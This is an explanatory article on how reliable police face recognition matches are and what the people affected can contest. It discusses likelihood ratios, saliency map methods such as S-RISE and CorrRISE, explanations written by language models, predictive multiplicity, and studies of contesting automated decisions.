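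Argueta and colleagues also tested whether the size of the database affects the next human check, the lineup. They had 104 students learn a man's face by sorting photographs, then look at six photographs one at a time and say whether any showed him. Some lineups included the man. In others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger that software found among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs. The students picked the man 55% of the time when he was included. They picked the stranger 8% of the time with the smallest set, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest. Those who wrongly picked somebody were more confident with the largest set than with the middle one.

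The students had studied photographs rather than witnessed a crime, all the faces were of Black men, and the largest set came from a later version of the image collection, so size was not the only difference between the sets. But the result still supports the argument that a lineup partly repeats the search. With the smallest set, a student was about 6.7 times as likely to pick the man as to pick the stranger who replaced him (55 ÷ 8.2). With the largest set, a student was only 2.7 times as likely to do so. In the Florida example, a lineup with that lower ratio would raise the chance that a candidate is the culprit from one in ten to about one in four. The real gain could be even smaller, because Florida's database is about 1,600 times larger than the students' largest set.

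### Likelihood ratios

The figure of 2.7 is a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the suspect is the culprit, divided by its probability if he is somebody else. Many forensic scientists want experts to report face comparisons in this form. For a similarity score, they estimate the upper number from pairs of pictures of one person and the lower number from pairs of different people. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither side. The expert reports only the ratio, and the court combines it with everything else it knows:

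odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In the Florida example, a match is 9 million times as probable for the culprit as for a stranger (0.9 ÷ 1 in 10 million). Before the search, the odds that any particular image showed the culprit were about 1 to 77 million, because a probability of 0.5 was spread over 38.5 million images. Multiplying these odds by 9 million gives about 0.12, so even with such a large ratio, the chance that the person matched is the culprit is again roughly one in ten.

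That is the method's main attraction, but it also leads to a common objection. A juror who hears "9 million times more likely" may consider the case settled, especially if nobody mentions that police found the suspect by searching millions of faces. Supporters answer that an expert can explain the starting odds, meaning the odds before the face comparison, and that "93% match" can lead to the same mistake without giving anybody a way to correct it.

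Other objections concern the lower number. It changes with the choice of "somebody else", who could be any stranger, a stranger of the same age and ethnicity, or the suspect's brother. Estimating it also takes many pairs of pictures as poor as the one in the case, and a laboratory with only clear photographs will produce a ratio that is too high. An examiner who compares faces by eye has no table of scores and may assign the ratio from experience, which critics say presents a judgement as a measurement. The ratio also covers only the comparison, so it could not have exposed the mistake in Angela Lipps's case, which was to assume that the face on the fake ID was the thief's.

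### Which numbers a person can use

The affected person rarely holds any of these figures, though some US courts have ordered prosecutors to disclose error rates. A lawyer who can get them could use them as follows:

| Figure | What it helps to argue | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and length of the candidate list | The search would have named somebody even if the culprit was not in the database | The system had a strict threshold |
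| Scores of the other candidates | Several people looked about equally similar | The first score is far above the second |
| Ranks of the suspect's other photographs | One picture matched by accident | There is only one picture on file |
| False match rate at the reported score, for this software version, similar pictures and the suspect's own group, with the number of people searched | The search probably returned strangers too | The rate is tiny and comes from comparable pictures |
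| How often the reviewer picks somebody from lists without the culprit | The human check adds little | The reviewer seldom does, and did not see the score |

These figures affect how much the match is worth as evidence. They can support an argument that police needed corroboration before an arrest, but they can't show that the suspect was somewhere else, as Richardson's timesheets did. They can also work against an innocent person. If a recent algorithm matched that person from a clear picture at a strict threshold, accurate figures will make the match look strong, and an alibi is a better defense.

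The scores of the other candidates are the easiest to ask for, because the software computed them during the search. The false match rate for comparable pictures is harder to get, because the police or the provider may never have measured it. In that case, the lawyer can still point out that the police are relying on a match without knowing how reliable it is.

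## What does a saliency map of a face match show?

Error rates and candidate scores help people judge how reliable a match is. Researchers in explainable face recognition study which parts of the two pictures produced the score, and most of them show the results as a saliency map, or heat map.

### Telling a person from a lookalike

Williford, May and Byrne (2020) built the field's first broad benchmark in *Explainable Face Recognition*, with funding from the US intelligence services. They started from a question an examiner might ask, which is why the software ranked one person on a candidate list above another. A map of only the probe and the top candidate doesn't answer this, because such maps highlight the eyes and nose of almost everybody. Their task therefore uses three pictures: the probe, another picture of the same person, and a picture of a lookalike. The map has to highlight the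 regions where the probe resembles the other picture of the same person more than it resembles the lookalike.

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows which regions a map should highlight, so there is nothing to check it against. The researchers therefore made lookalikes from 561 pictures of 95 people, using software to repaint one region of each face, such as the nose or the eyebrows. Each lookalike differed from the original only in that region, so a good map had to highlight it. This gave them 3,648 sets of three pictures.

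Each map was scored by replacing the pixels it highlighted in the probe with pixels from a repainted version, then checking whether the software now matched the probe to the lookalike. For one network, the best method switched the match in 44% of the sets when it highlighted 1% of the unchanged face by mistake, and in 82% when it highlighted 5%. These figures cover only the 543 sets in which the network could tell the two faces apart.

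Williford and colleagues also looked at maps of ordinary photographs, which highlighted the eyes, nose, brow and mouth. They found no evidence that the networks used scars, moles or other marks. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, and the Florida police used different software. But software that ignores scars could have given Robert Dillon a high score despite his scars.

### S-RISE, step by step

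Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, objected that a face recognition system compares two pictures, never three, and checks the score against a threshold. Their method, S-RISE, therefore explains each pair separately and sets the maps side by side. It needs only the scores, so an outsider who could run a company's software many times could use it without seeing the code.

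1. Create N random masks, 1,000 by default. A mask has a value for every pixel, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible).
2. Lay the first mask over the probe, leave the other picture as it is, and record the similarity score.
3. Do the same with every other mask.
4. Multiply each mask by its score and add up the results. If sᵢ is the score with mask Mᵢ, the map is H = s₁M₁ + s₂M₂ + … + s_N M_N.
5. Repeat the procedure with the other picture masked, and then for the probe and the lookalike.
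6. Scale the maps, weight them by the difference between the two pairs' scores, and colour them.

A pixel ends up bright if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible. In this invented example, the face has only three regions and each mask hides one of them:

| Hidden region | Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | Eyes, mouth | 0.7 |
| Mouth | Eyes, forehead | 0.6 |
| Eyes | Mouth, forehead | 0.2 |

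The eyes get 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, the mouth 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and the forehead 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The map is brightest at the eyes because the score fell sharply when the mask hid them.

Maps for pairs of the same person were strongly coloured, while maps for lookalikes were much paler. Lu and Ebrahimi think the pale colours explain why the software rejected the lookalike. But step 6 weights the maps by the scores, so some of that paleness only reflects the score.

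They also checked that the maps depend on the software, since a method that simply coloured the middle of every face would look convincing. When they loaded the network with settings trained for an unrelated task, the maps no longer made sense. With the working network, the maps highlighted the eyes of faces in medical masks and the mouth and nose of faces in sunglasses.

### Maps of differences

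*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024), a later paper by the same group, covers both verification and identification. In verification, the explanation should highlight the similar regions for a reported match and the dissimilar ones for a rejection. In identification, it should give one map for each of the top candidates, of which there are five in the paper's examples. In one search, the map for the third candidate highlighted the nose, and the maps for the fourth and fifth highlighted their glasses.

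The CorrRISE method also hides random parts of a picture but combines the scores differently. For each pixel, it calculates how the pixel's visibility correlates with the score, on a scale from −1 to 1. It marks pixels with a positive correlation as similar and those with a negative one as dissimilar.

In the invented example, CorrRISE gives 0.98 for the eyes, −0.33 for the mouth and −0.65 for the forehead. From the same three scores, S-RISE gave the mouth a middling value, while CorrRISE marks it as dissimilar. The mouth's value is negative because every mask had to hide something, and hiding the mouth lowered the score less than hiding the eyes. It doesn't necessarily mean that the two mouths differ. The effect should be weaker with 1,000 masks, but it may help to explain why CorrRISE often marks the background as dissimilar in two pictures of the same person.

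A person whom the software has wrongly matched would want a map of the regions where their face differs from the culprit's. CorrRISE is worst at this kind of map. If two faces already have a low similarity score, hiding part of one hardly changes the score, so the method has little to measure.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Researchers test a map by checking whether the highlighted pixels affect the software's result. In the deletion test, they remove pixels from the photo, starting with those brightest on the map, and see how quickly the software stops recognising the person. In the insertion test, they start with a blank picture and add pixels in the same order. If the map is good, a few pixels are enough to change the result.

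Lu and Ebrahimi used 50 sets of three pictures to measure how many pixels they had to delete or insert to reverse the software's decision. With saliency maps made from only 10 masks, they had to delete 45% of the picture or insert 36%. With maps made from 1,000 masks, deleting 21% or inserting 14% was enough.

Lu and colleagues instead measured the software's accuracy on a whole test collection as they removed or added pixels, and averaged it over all the steps. For pairs of the same person, CorrRISE scored 23.4 on deletion, where lower is better, and Grad-CAM, an older method designed for classifying images, scored 50.0. For maps of differences, CorrRISE scored 79.6, or 63.7 after a correction to the method, and the best competing method scored 45.0. That method traces the match score back through the network, which generally requires internal access. An outsider who can only see match scores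 therefore gets a less accurate map of the differences.

A good result in these tests shows that the highlighted pixels influenced this software's score, but not whether the two pictures show the same person. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers because their noses and mouths look alike. Hiding the noses and mouths would bring the score below the threshold, and the map would pass the test. Lu and colleagues show false matches of this kind, in which the maps highlight the nose and mouth and mark almost nothing as dissimilar. In another example, one network wrongly matched two people and a second network correctly rejected them, and each network's map fitted its own decision.

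The tests have other weaknesses:

- A face with pieces missing is unlike anything in the network's training pictures, so the score may fall partly because the picture looks strange. Lu and Ebrahimi fill the gaps with the picture's average value to reduce this. Xu, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Discriminative Deep Feature Visualization for Explainable Face Recognition*, blur the pixels instead.
- Methods can score almost equally well and highlight different things. For the top candidate in one search, CorrRISE and another masking method highlighted the nose and beard, a third method the eyebrows and a fourth the nose. In the deletion test for identification, all four scored between 14.3 and 15.2, so the test gives little reason to prefer one map over another.

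One way to avoid the second problem is to build the map into the software. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) describes a network that compares faces through small patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so the explanation comes from the comparison itself. The method closest to it in the insertion and deletion tests is slower, because it has to run the software 2,260 times to make one map. But a police force would have to replace its software to use the network, and the network can't explain a match that the old software has already made.

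### What people use the maps for

The European research project XAIface put several of these methods into one toolkit, which Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues describe in *XAIface*. The project's industrial supporters include IDEMIA, which sells face recognition software. Two of the toolkit's four parts, including CorrRISE, make heat maps by masking. In a public web demonstration, users pick two faces and see the result with an explanation. They can also compress a picture or apply a beauty filter.

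The third part divides a face into patches, such as the forehead, the cheeks and the corners of the mouth, and colours each by whether it counts for or against the decision. These patches are easier to discuss than a blur of colour. But the colours come from a separate program that does its own matching, so they show why that program reached its result. The main software may have reached the same result for other reasons. Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues recommend this method mainly for matches the main software made with high confidence.

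The fourth part is a search for patterns across a test set of 6,000 pairs of pictures, half of them matching. A program guessed the gender and age of the people in the pictures. It got the gender right about 81% of the time in pairs that the face recognition software had judged correctly, and about 74% in pairs that it had judged wrongly. The age guesses were slightly better in the pairs that the software had judged wrongly. Pictures that make gender hard to guess may also be hard to match, but the age result suggests that general difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

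Saliency maps are most obviously useful to developers. In one of the toolkit's examples, the beard contributed heavily to a match. Because beards can be shaved off, a developer who sees this often might add training pictures of the same men with and without one. Xu and colleagues found that, for two pairs of strangers, the regions that raised the score lay only in the background, which suggests cropping the pictures more tightly. In a pair that the software wrongly rejected, CorrRISE highlighted an eye that was visible from the front but hidden in profile. The remedy is a better picture or more training on profiles.

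An examiner could use the maps to discount a candidate. If the maps show that the fourth and fifth candidates on a list were matched because of their glasses, the examiner can disregard that resemblance and compare the faces. An auditor needs many maps, since a single one may be a fluke. Lu and colleagues conclude that CorrRISE shows no significant bias between groups, but they base this on eight pairs of people of various ages, genders and ethnicities, which is too few to establish it.

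### Written explanations from language models

A layperson can't tell from a heat map over the nose what is similar about the two noses. Some researchers therefore ask AI models to explain matches in words. *Found in Translation* (2025) gives a small language model a table of how much each region of the face added to the score, and has it write the table out as text. The text is accurate only if the table is accurate and the language model copies it faithfully.

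Other projects show the two pictures to a model that accepts both images and text. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) tested three commercial models on difficult pairs that a face recognition network called AdaFace had already scored. GPT-4o consistently named sensible features, such as the shape of the eyelids or the bridge of the nose, and corrected some of AdaFace's mistakes. Grok-4 also did well, while Gemini failed to produce meaningful explanations. But all three described what they found in the pictures and had no part in AdaFace's calculation, so the features they named may not be the ones that determined its score.

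A language model can also be trained to explain differences between faces, as *VerLM* (2026) was, using examples that another language model generated and people then checked. *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) examined whether such explanations can be trusted. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed that study and reported that the models matched faces better when they also received a face recognition system's score and decision. According to the review, the models still cited features that couldn't be verified or weren't there. A model that is given the decision can generate a justification for it even when the pictures don't support one.

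Estrada-Real and colleagues had the language models do the matching themselves, so at least the same program made and explained each match decision. They gave four openly available models 200,000 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person, and asked for a score between 0 and 1 with a written justification. They then read the justifications for selected difficult cases.

In one case the model Gemma gave pictures of two different people a score of 0.92. It wrote that the eye shape, the bridge and tip of the nose, and the mouth were "nearly identical", and that the jawline and cheekbones also aligned closely. The researchers judged this explanation specific and grounded in the pictures. The faces did look alike, and the explanation described the resemblance accurately, but the match was wrong. A person falsely matched this way would find nothing in the explanation to dispute.

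Some explanations did expose a mistake. Two models described two pictures of one person as showing a man and a woman, apparently because one picture also contained a second face. In a crowded photograph, Gemma's review of the other models' justifications pointed out that they had compared the wrong people. An affected person could use an explanation like that, because anyone can check which faces the software compared. In another case, the review introduced the mistake. Another model, asked to review two low scores, compared two people within the same photograph and gave them a score of 0.9.

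The written justifications made hardly any difference to accuracy. A third model that combined the scores of two others had a best error rate of 1.17%, measured at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. When it was also given the justifications, its best rate was 1.22%.

Gemma alone had an error rate of 1.30% by this measure, against 5.57% for MagFace, a specialised face recognition network. The comparison probably overstates Gemma's advantage. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, MagFace judged 99.83% of pairs from the same photograph collection correctly, so the way the pictures were prepared may have lowered its accuracy here. The language models may also have seen the collection in training, since it is public. At a strict threshold that lets through one false match in 10,000 comparisons, Gemma missed 21% of the pairs that showed the same person and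 MagFace about 6%. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026), which used six test collections, also found that language models lag behind specialised systems where high precision matters. A search of millions of faces needs a threshold far stricter than one in 10,000.

Testers could adapt the deletion test to written explanations. If an explanation attributes a match to the nose, they can hide the nose, see whether the score falls, and compare the result with hiding a feature the explanation doesn't mention. Reading the text for plausibility, as Estrada-Real and colleagues did, can't show whether the nose affected the score.

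### Do the explanations help people judge faces?

The tests of S-RISE and CorrRISE measure how the software's output changes when pixels are removed, and they involve no people. *Found in Translation* did ask users to rate how clear its explanations were, but a clear explanation of a false match could make a reviewer more likely to accept it. Estrada-Real and colleagues leave the effect on human understanding to future work. These studies therefore give no figure for human accuracy to compare with the roughly 70% of searches in which professional examiners picked the right person from a list of eight.

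A fairly simple study could test whether saliency maps help examiners reject false matches. Researchers could show examiners pairs of faces from real searches, including some in which the software had ranked a stranger first. One group would see only the pictures, a second would also see the correct map, and a third would see a map taken from an unrelated pair. The researchers would count how often each group accepted a stranger as a match. If the second and third groups did equally well, the examiners would be responding to the presence of a map and not to its content.

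Saliency maps could make reviewers more likely to confirm a false match. A search picks out a stranger because parts of their face resemble the culprit's, and a map of similar regions directs the reviewer to those parts. The reviewer might see that the noses are alike, for example, and confirm the match. A map of the differences would direct them to better evidence, if it were accurate enough.

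## Can an explanation of the model show that a decision was wrong?

Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches someone, who is then shown a saliency map that correctly marks the regions that produced the match. That person needs proof that the match was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations of a model can reveal a fault in the model but can't show that a particular decision was wrong. Their examples are loans and accusations of cheating, but most of their argument consists of definitions and proofs, so whether it applies to face recognition depends on its assumptions.

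### Wrong about the person, or wrong about the data

A bank that refuses a loan can be wrong about whether the applicant would have repaid, or about what its data support. Its model estimates the probability that people with the applicant's income, debts and so on will repay, and the bank lends if the estimate is above a threshold. The bank makes the second error if the true probability is above the threshold but the estimate is below it.

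A decision can be wrong about a person even when the data support it. If nine in ten applicants with the same record default, a bank that refuses all ten has judged its data correctly but turned away the one who would have repaid. Similarly, photographs of identical twins may well support a match even though they show two people.

In both cases, Freiesleben and colleagues hold the organisation to its own standards. The applicant argues that the bank got her case wrong under its own rules, not that the threshold is unfair. The researchers prefer this approach because most disputes never reach a court, and an organisation committed to its rules has a reason to reverse a decision that breaks them.

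### Why an absurd explanation isn't enough

An explanation can help somebody find a fault in a model if it conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three methods, each with a rule of thumb that it might violate:

- A counterfactual explanation describes a case very similar to the person's that would have received the opposite decision, such as the same applicant with slightly higher savings. The rule of thumb is that nearly identical cases deserve the same decision.
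- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many small changes to the person's data, records how the model's output moves, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which features raise the output nearby and which lower it. The rule of thumb is that a change for the better, such as a higher income, shouldn't hurt.
- Anchors looks for a short condition, such as "no savings and a loan longer than three years", under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar people. The rule of thumb is that certain facts are reason enough for a decision, and the condition may contradict it.

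Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have lent to a nearly identical applicant. If the two deserve the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which.

In the paper's counterexample, each applicant has a single number between 0 and 1, which is also the true probability that they will repay, and the bank wants to lend to everyone at 0.5 or above. But its model's estimate is twice the applicant's number up to 0.5 and then falls back towards zero, so the bank lends to people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. At 0.26, her estimate would be 0.52 and she would get the loan. She has found a real fault in the model, which is that it lends at 0.26, but the bank was right to refuse her because her probability of repaying is below 0.5.

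LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. For an applicant whose number is 0.60, a higher number lowers the model's estimate, which is absurd. Yet the bank lends to her and to everyone with a number close to hers, and all of those decisions are right even though the estimates are wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues also produced such a conflict with real data on 1,000 German loans. Their model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks and would have approved her for 1,382. They chose the most extreme case they could find, from a model they had deliberately allowed to fit its training data too closely. It judged 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. Even here, the applicant can't tell whether the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382 is the mistake. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so finding one nearby is weak evidence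 about her own case. If the rule of thumb doesn't apply, as when a bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, the conflict gives her no evidence at all.

### From loans to faces

A saliency map of a face may look much the same for a true match and for a lookalike, because in both cases it marks the regions that raised the score. Freiesleben and colleagues do not discuss these maps, so extending their argument to them needs separate evidence. Lu and colleagues' definition supports the extension, since their maps show which regions of two matched faces are similar "to the model". These maps describe the model's decision but don't test whether it was correct.

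The published examples mostly fit the claim. In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023), maps of true matches centred on the eyes, nose and mouth, and maps of false matches also highlighted the nose and mouth, but more weakly. An examiner could use the weaker highlighting to identify a false match only if true matches from poor pictures didn't also produce weak maps, and the paper's two false matches can't settle this.

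*Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) found that maps comparing different people showed more dissimilar regions than maps comparing pictures of the same person. Its examples are three pairs of each kind from a standard photograph collection. Two people from such a collection usually look less alike than a suspect and the closest stranger among millions, so the finding probably overstates how much a map would help after a police search. One of the same-person pairs is a counterpart to the LIME example. Covering the eyes and mouth raised the software's similarity score, which an examiner would find absurd even though both pictures showed the same person.

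The templates may contain more useful information than the maps. In *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022) trained a second program on the differences between the templates of artificial lookalikes, which they made by blending faces. It separated real lookalikes from true matches with an error rate of about 2.7%, at the setting where both kinds of error are equally common. Nobody has shown that this works on blurred stills from street cameras. But unlike a map of similar regions, a test for lookalikes addresses whether the system matched someone to a person who only looks like them.

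### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues then discuss evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One kind comes from comparing the model with others that are equally justified. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Repeating the training with different choices produces a model that is about as accurate overall but decides some cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

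Suppose that a provider trains ten versions of its software, and that for one pair of pictures seven return "match" and three return "no match". If the pictures really support a match, three of the ten are wrong. If they don't, seven are wrong. A version picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this pair:

chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share returning "match", share returning "no match")

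Ten versions give only a rough estimate of this minimum, and the estimate is slightly too low on average. The police cannot dismiss the three versions that gave a different result unless they have a reason to think their own version is better.

The 30%, however, applies to a version picked blindly, and the police already know that theirs returned "match", as most of the others did. Suppose, for illustration, that each version judges 70% of pairs correctly, that their errors are independent, and that a true match was as likely as not beforehand. A "match" result would then be correct about 97% of the time if seven of the ten versions returned it, but only about 3% of the time if three did. A person contesting a match therefore needs to know whether the police's version was in the majority, as well as how large the minority was. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes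 the general point that disagreement shows that a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct.

Disagreement between models may also be rare. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that all of its models agreed on nearly 70% of people, and that two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, because the models mostly made the same errors. However, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) compared models of almost equal accuracy on data about violent reoffending and found that they gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

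Shared errors are the main weakness of this kind of evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues count models as equals only if they come from the same training data and development process, which also makes them likely to fail together. The 2023 saliency study used three well-known face recognition networks, ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace, with the same design and training pictures. Each judged more than 99.5% of pairs correctly in a standard test. But if the training pictures included few people of a suspect's age and ethnicity, all three might give pairs of strangers from that group similarity scores that are too high. The formula would then give a minimum error of zero, even though the match could be wrong.

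Comparing products from different companies reduces the overlap, but then the police can reply that the product that gave a different result is worse. For example, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match John Lennon with himself, but that was not evidence against the newer ones.

Lookalikes are the hardest case. Rathgeb and colleagues found that pairs of lookalikes get very high similarity scores, and *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) reports that four of the best tools of the time accepted lookalikes at very high rates. A search of millions of faces tends to pick out lookalikes, so ten versions might all return "match" for an innocent suspect.

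The proof also assumes that the input contains no errors. If the probe image is blurred, all ten versions may give the result the image supports and still be wrong about the person. Running them on several frames from the same video would show whether the match depends on one bad frame.

### Wrong inputs

A person can also contest a decision by showing that the organisation used wrong information about them. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Huang and Grote think it would be better for the bank to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

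According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a decision is wrong by the bank's own standards if the applicant can prove what the correct data are and the model reaches a different decision with them. This assumes that the model is reliable, which the bank can hardly deny while using it. To find out whether the correction changes the decision, applicants would need what-if access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of inputs that they choose.

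The inputs to a face search can be wrong in several ways:

- An analyst may have edited the probe image, for example by pasting in another person's eyes. Running the search again with the original frame would show whether the match depends on the edit.
- The probe image may show somebody other than the culprit, like the photograph on the fake ID in Angela Lipps's case. Running the search again would not reveal this.
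- The reference photograph may be filed under the wrong name. The two pictures may then show the same person, and only the name needs correcting.

A second search can also mislead. If the original frame is much worse than the edited one, even the real culprit might drop off the candidate list. A person's absence from the new list would therefore show that the match depended on the edit, but not that the person is innocent.

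Huang and Grote would let people query a model several times and give them a case worker who knows the system, the law and earlier disputes. They would limit the number of queries because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. In face recognition, the privacy risk depends on the task. A new search of a police database returns other people's photographs, while comparing the probe image with a few more pictures of the suspect reveals nothing about anyone else.

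### Evidence the software never had

The third kind of evidence, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, comes from outside the data the model uses. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. A person accused because of a face match might have an alibi, like the timesheets that cleared Jalil Richardson. They can accept that the two faces look alike and that the software worked properly, because the alibi bears directly on who committed the crime.

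The argument relies on the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues present a proof that a decision-maker who weighs extra evidence correctly will, on average, make no more mistakes about the facts than before. The proof works in general only when the threshold for acting is 50%.

Suppose that police arrest anybody with more than a 30% chance of being the culprit, and that 100 suspects in separate cases each have a 25% chance. Police arrest nobody and miss 25 culprits. New evidence then raises the chance to 40% for half of the suspects and lowers it to 10% for the other half. Police now arrest 50 people, 30 of them innocent, and miss five culprits, so the number of mistakes rises from 25 to 35. The evidence is still useful by the police's own standards, because a 30% threshold implies that missing a culprit is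 more than twice as bad as arresting an innocent person. But even if police weigh all the evidence, innocent people are only as well protected as the threshold allows.

None of this weakens a good alibi, which can only lower the chance that the suspect is the culprit. In practice, though, the software can't combine an alibi with a similarity score. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that the person has to explain why the new evidence matters and negotiate with the decision-maker.

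### When an opponent chooses the explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the right decision, and they acknowledge that this isn't true of many real disputes. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that has to explain a refusal to a customer who may use the explanation against it. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and often the data the method uses for comparison. It doesn't have to falsify anything, because there is no single correct explanation for the customer to hold it to.

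Their experiments show how much room this leaves:

- Four methods explained the same prediction about the same person. One found that the first of 12 features contributed strongly, and another gave most weight to the ninth.
- On a set of German credit data, a typical complex model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions for a diabetes data set, but a widely used method, SHAP, could explain the same prediction differently depending on the model.
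- SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of a model trained on random labels.

All of these experiments used tabular data, but people can also choose between explanations of face matches, because saliency methods that do almost equally well in tests can highlight different features. A police force defending a match could pick the saliency map that looks most convincing to a jury.

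Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can run the system to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. For a face match, the examiner could feed in other frames from the video, other photographs of the suspect and pictures of similar-looking strangers, and see which score above the threshold. Bordt and colleagues still consider explanations useful for fixing models and for scientific work, where everybody wants the same thing.

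Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, studied whether evidence affected the outcomes of legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Of the 168 disputes, 120 had ended. In those, people who had obtained at least some evidence of how the system behaved won 101 of 109 cases, while those with none won one of 11. An explanation that gave people nothing to test, such as "your score was 42" without the threshold, helped them about as little as no explanation.

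These figures don't show that plaintiffs win because they have access to evidence. Stewart thinks selection almost certainly explains part of the gap, since plaintiffs with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. He also classified the cases by himself, and in borderline cases he counted plaintiffs as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is itself a sign of a strong case.

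### What an explanation can still do

An explanation that can't overturn a decision may still justify a review, which is all that Huang and Grote require. They describe Yaojun, a vegan rated by a hospital's model as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that the model would not have given him this rating if he ate meat. The model probably associates vegan diets with low iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation doesn't prove the prediction wrong, but it lets him see that he should mention his thalassaemia.

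A saliency map could also help. If it highlights the eyes, and the analyst's notes show that the eyes came from another person's photograph, the defence has a strong reason to demand a new search. The map is useful here because the analyst recorded the edit.

An explanation may also make the reviewer trust the model more. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made predictions with a model's help. Those who saw the fullest display followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. When they made errors, they were also more likely to have been following the model. To guard against this, the reviewer could judge the pictures before seeing the map, as with scores.

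Discrimination is the clearest case in which an explanation can itself show that a decision was wrong. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, that counterfactual shows that the employer wrongly relied on race. Finding such a counterfactual may take many queries. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her as a white man. With five such characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

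People can also miss discrimination that an explanation doesn't spell out. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped participants recognise an unfair model when it used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a proxy for that characteristic. A face template has no separate entry for ethnicity, so an explanation of a single match is unlikely to expose this kind of bias. Error rates for each ethnic group would be better evidence.

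Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that providers state the limits of each explanation in plain language. Their sample card is for a loan applicant whom a bank has refused for lack of savings and advised to save 100 marks. The card adds that:

- the advice holds as long as her savings stay above that amount and she doesn't open a current account;
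- other changes, such as a new job, could alter the result;
- similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same refusal and the same advice.

To write such a card, the provider has to calculate how far the applicant's data can change before the explanation stops being true. For the model that refused 1,344 marks and approved 1,382, the card might show a tiny range, and the applicant would learn that the model behaves erratically around her case. This would still only show an error near her case, but she would not have to search for it. The provider could choose a flattering explanation for the card, though an examiner who can run the model could at least check the stated ranges.

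Günther and colleagues designed their cards for tables of data, not images, and have not yet tested them on users. A card for a face match could show whether the score stays above the threshold when the software compares the next video frame or a slightly blurred copy of the probe. It could also show how often the software produces a similar map for false matches with comparable scores, though a provider would have to collect many false matches to calculate this. If similar maps were about as common for false matches as for true ones, the card would need a warning that the map is not evidence of a correct match.

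## What do people ask for when they contest an automated decision?

Researchers who develop explanation methods usually start from what they can compute about a model. Other researchers have asked people affected by automated decisions what they would want to know and what help they would need. Most of these studies concern housing, loans, welfare or social media, where a mistake rarely leads to jail.

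### What 21 hosts wanted to know

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people in six countries who had rented out their homes to tourists. The interviews were about a system the city of Amsterdam had designed to rank reports of illegal holiday rentals. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports an address, a model estimates the probability of illegal letting from records about the residents, the building and earlier cases. Officials then decide whether to investigate. The system was not yet in use, so it had not flagged any of the participants.

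Each participant received a letter with their name and address and their city's logo. It warned them for illegally renting out their home, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then read an information sheet about the system, with a list of features that had supposedly raised their risk estimate.

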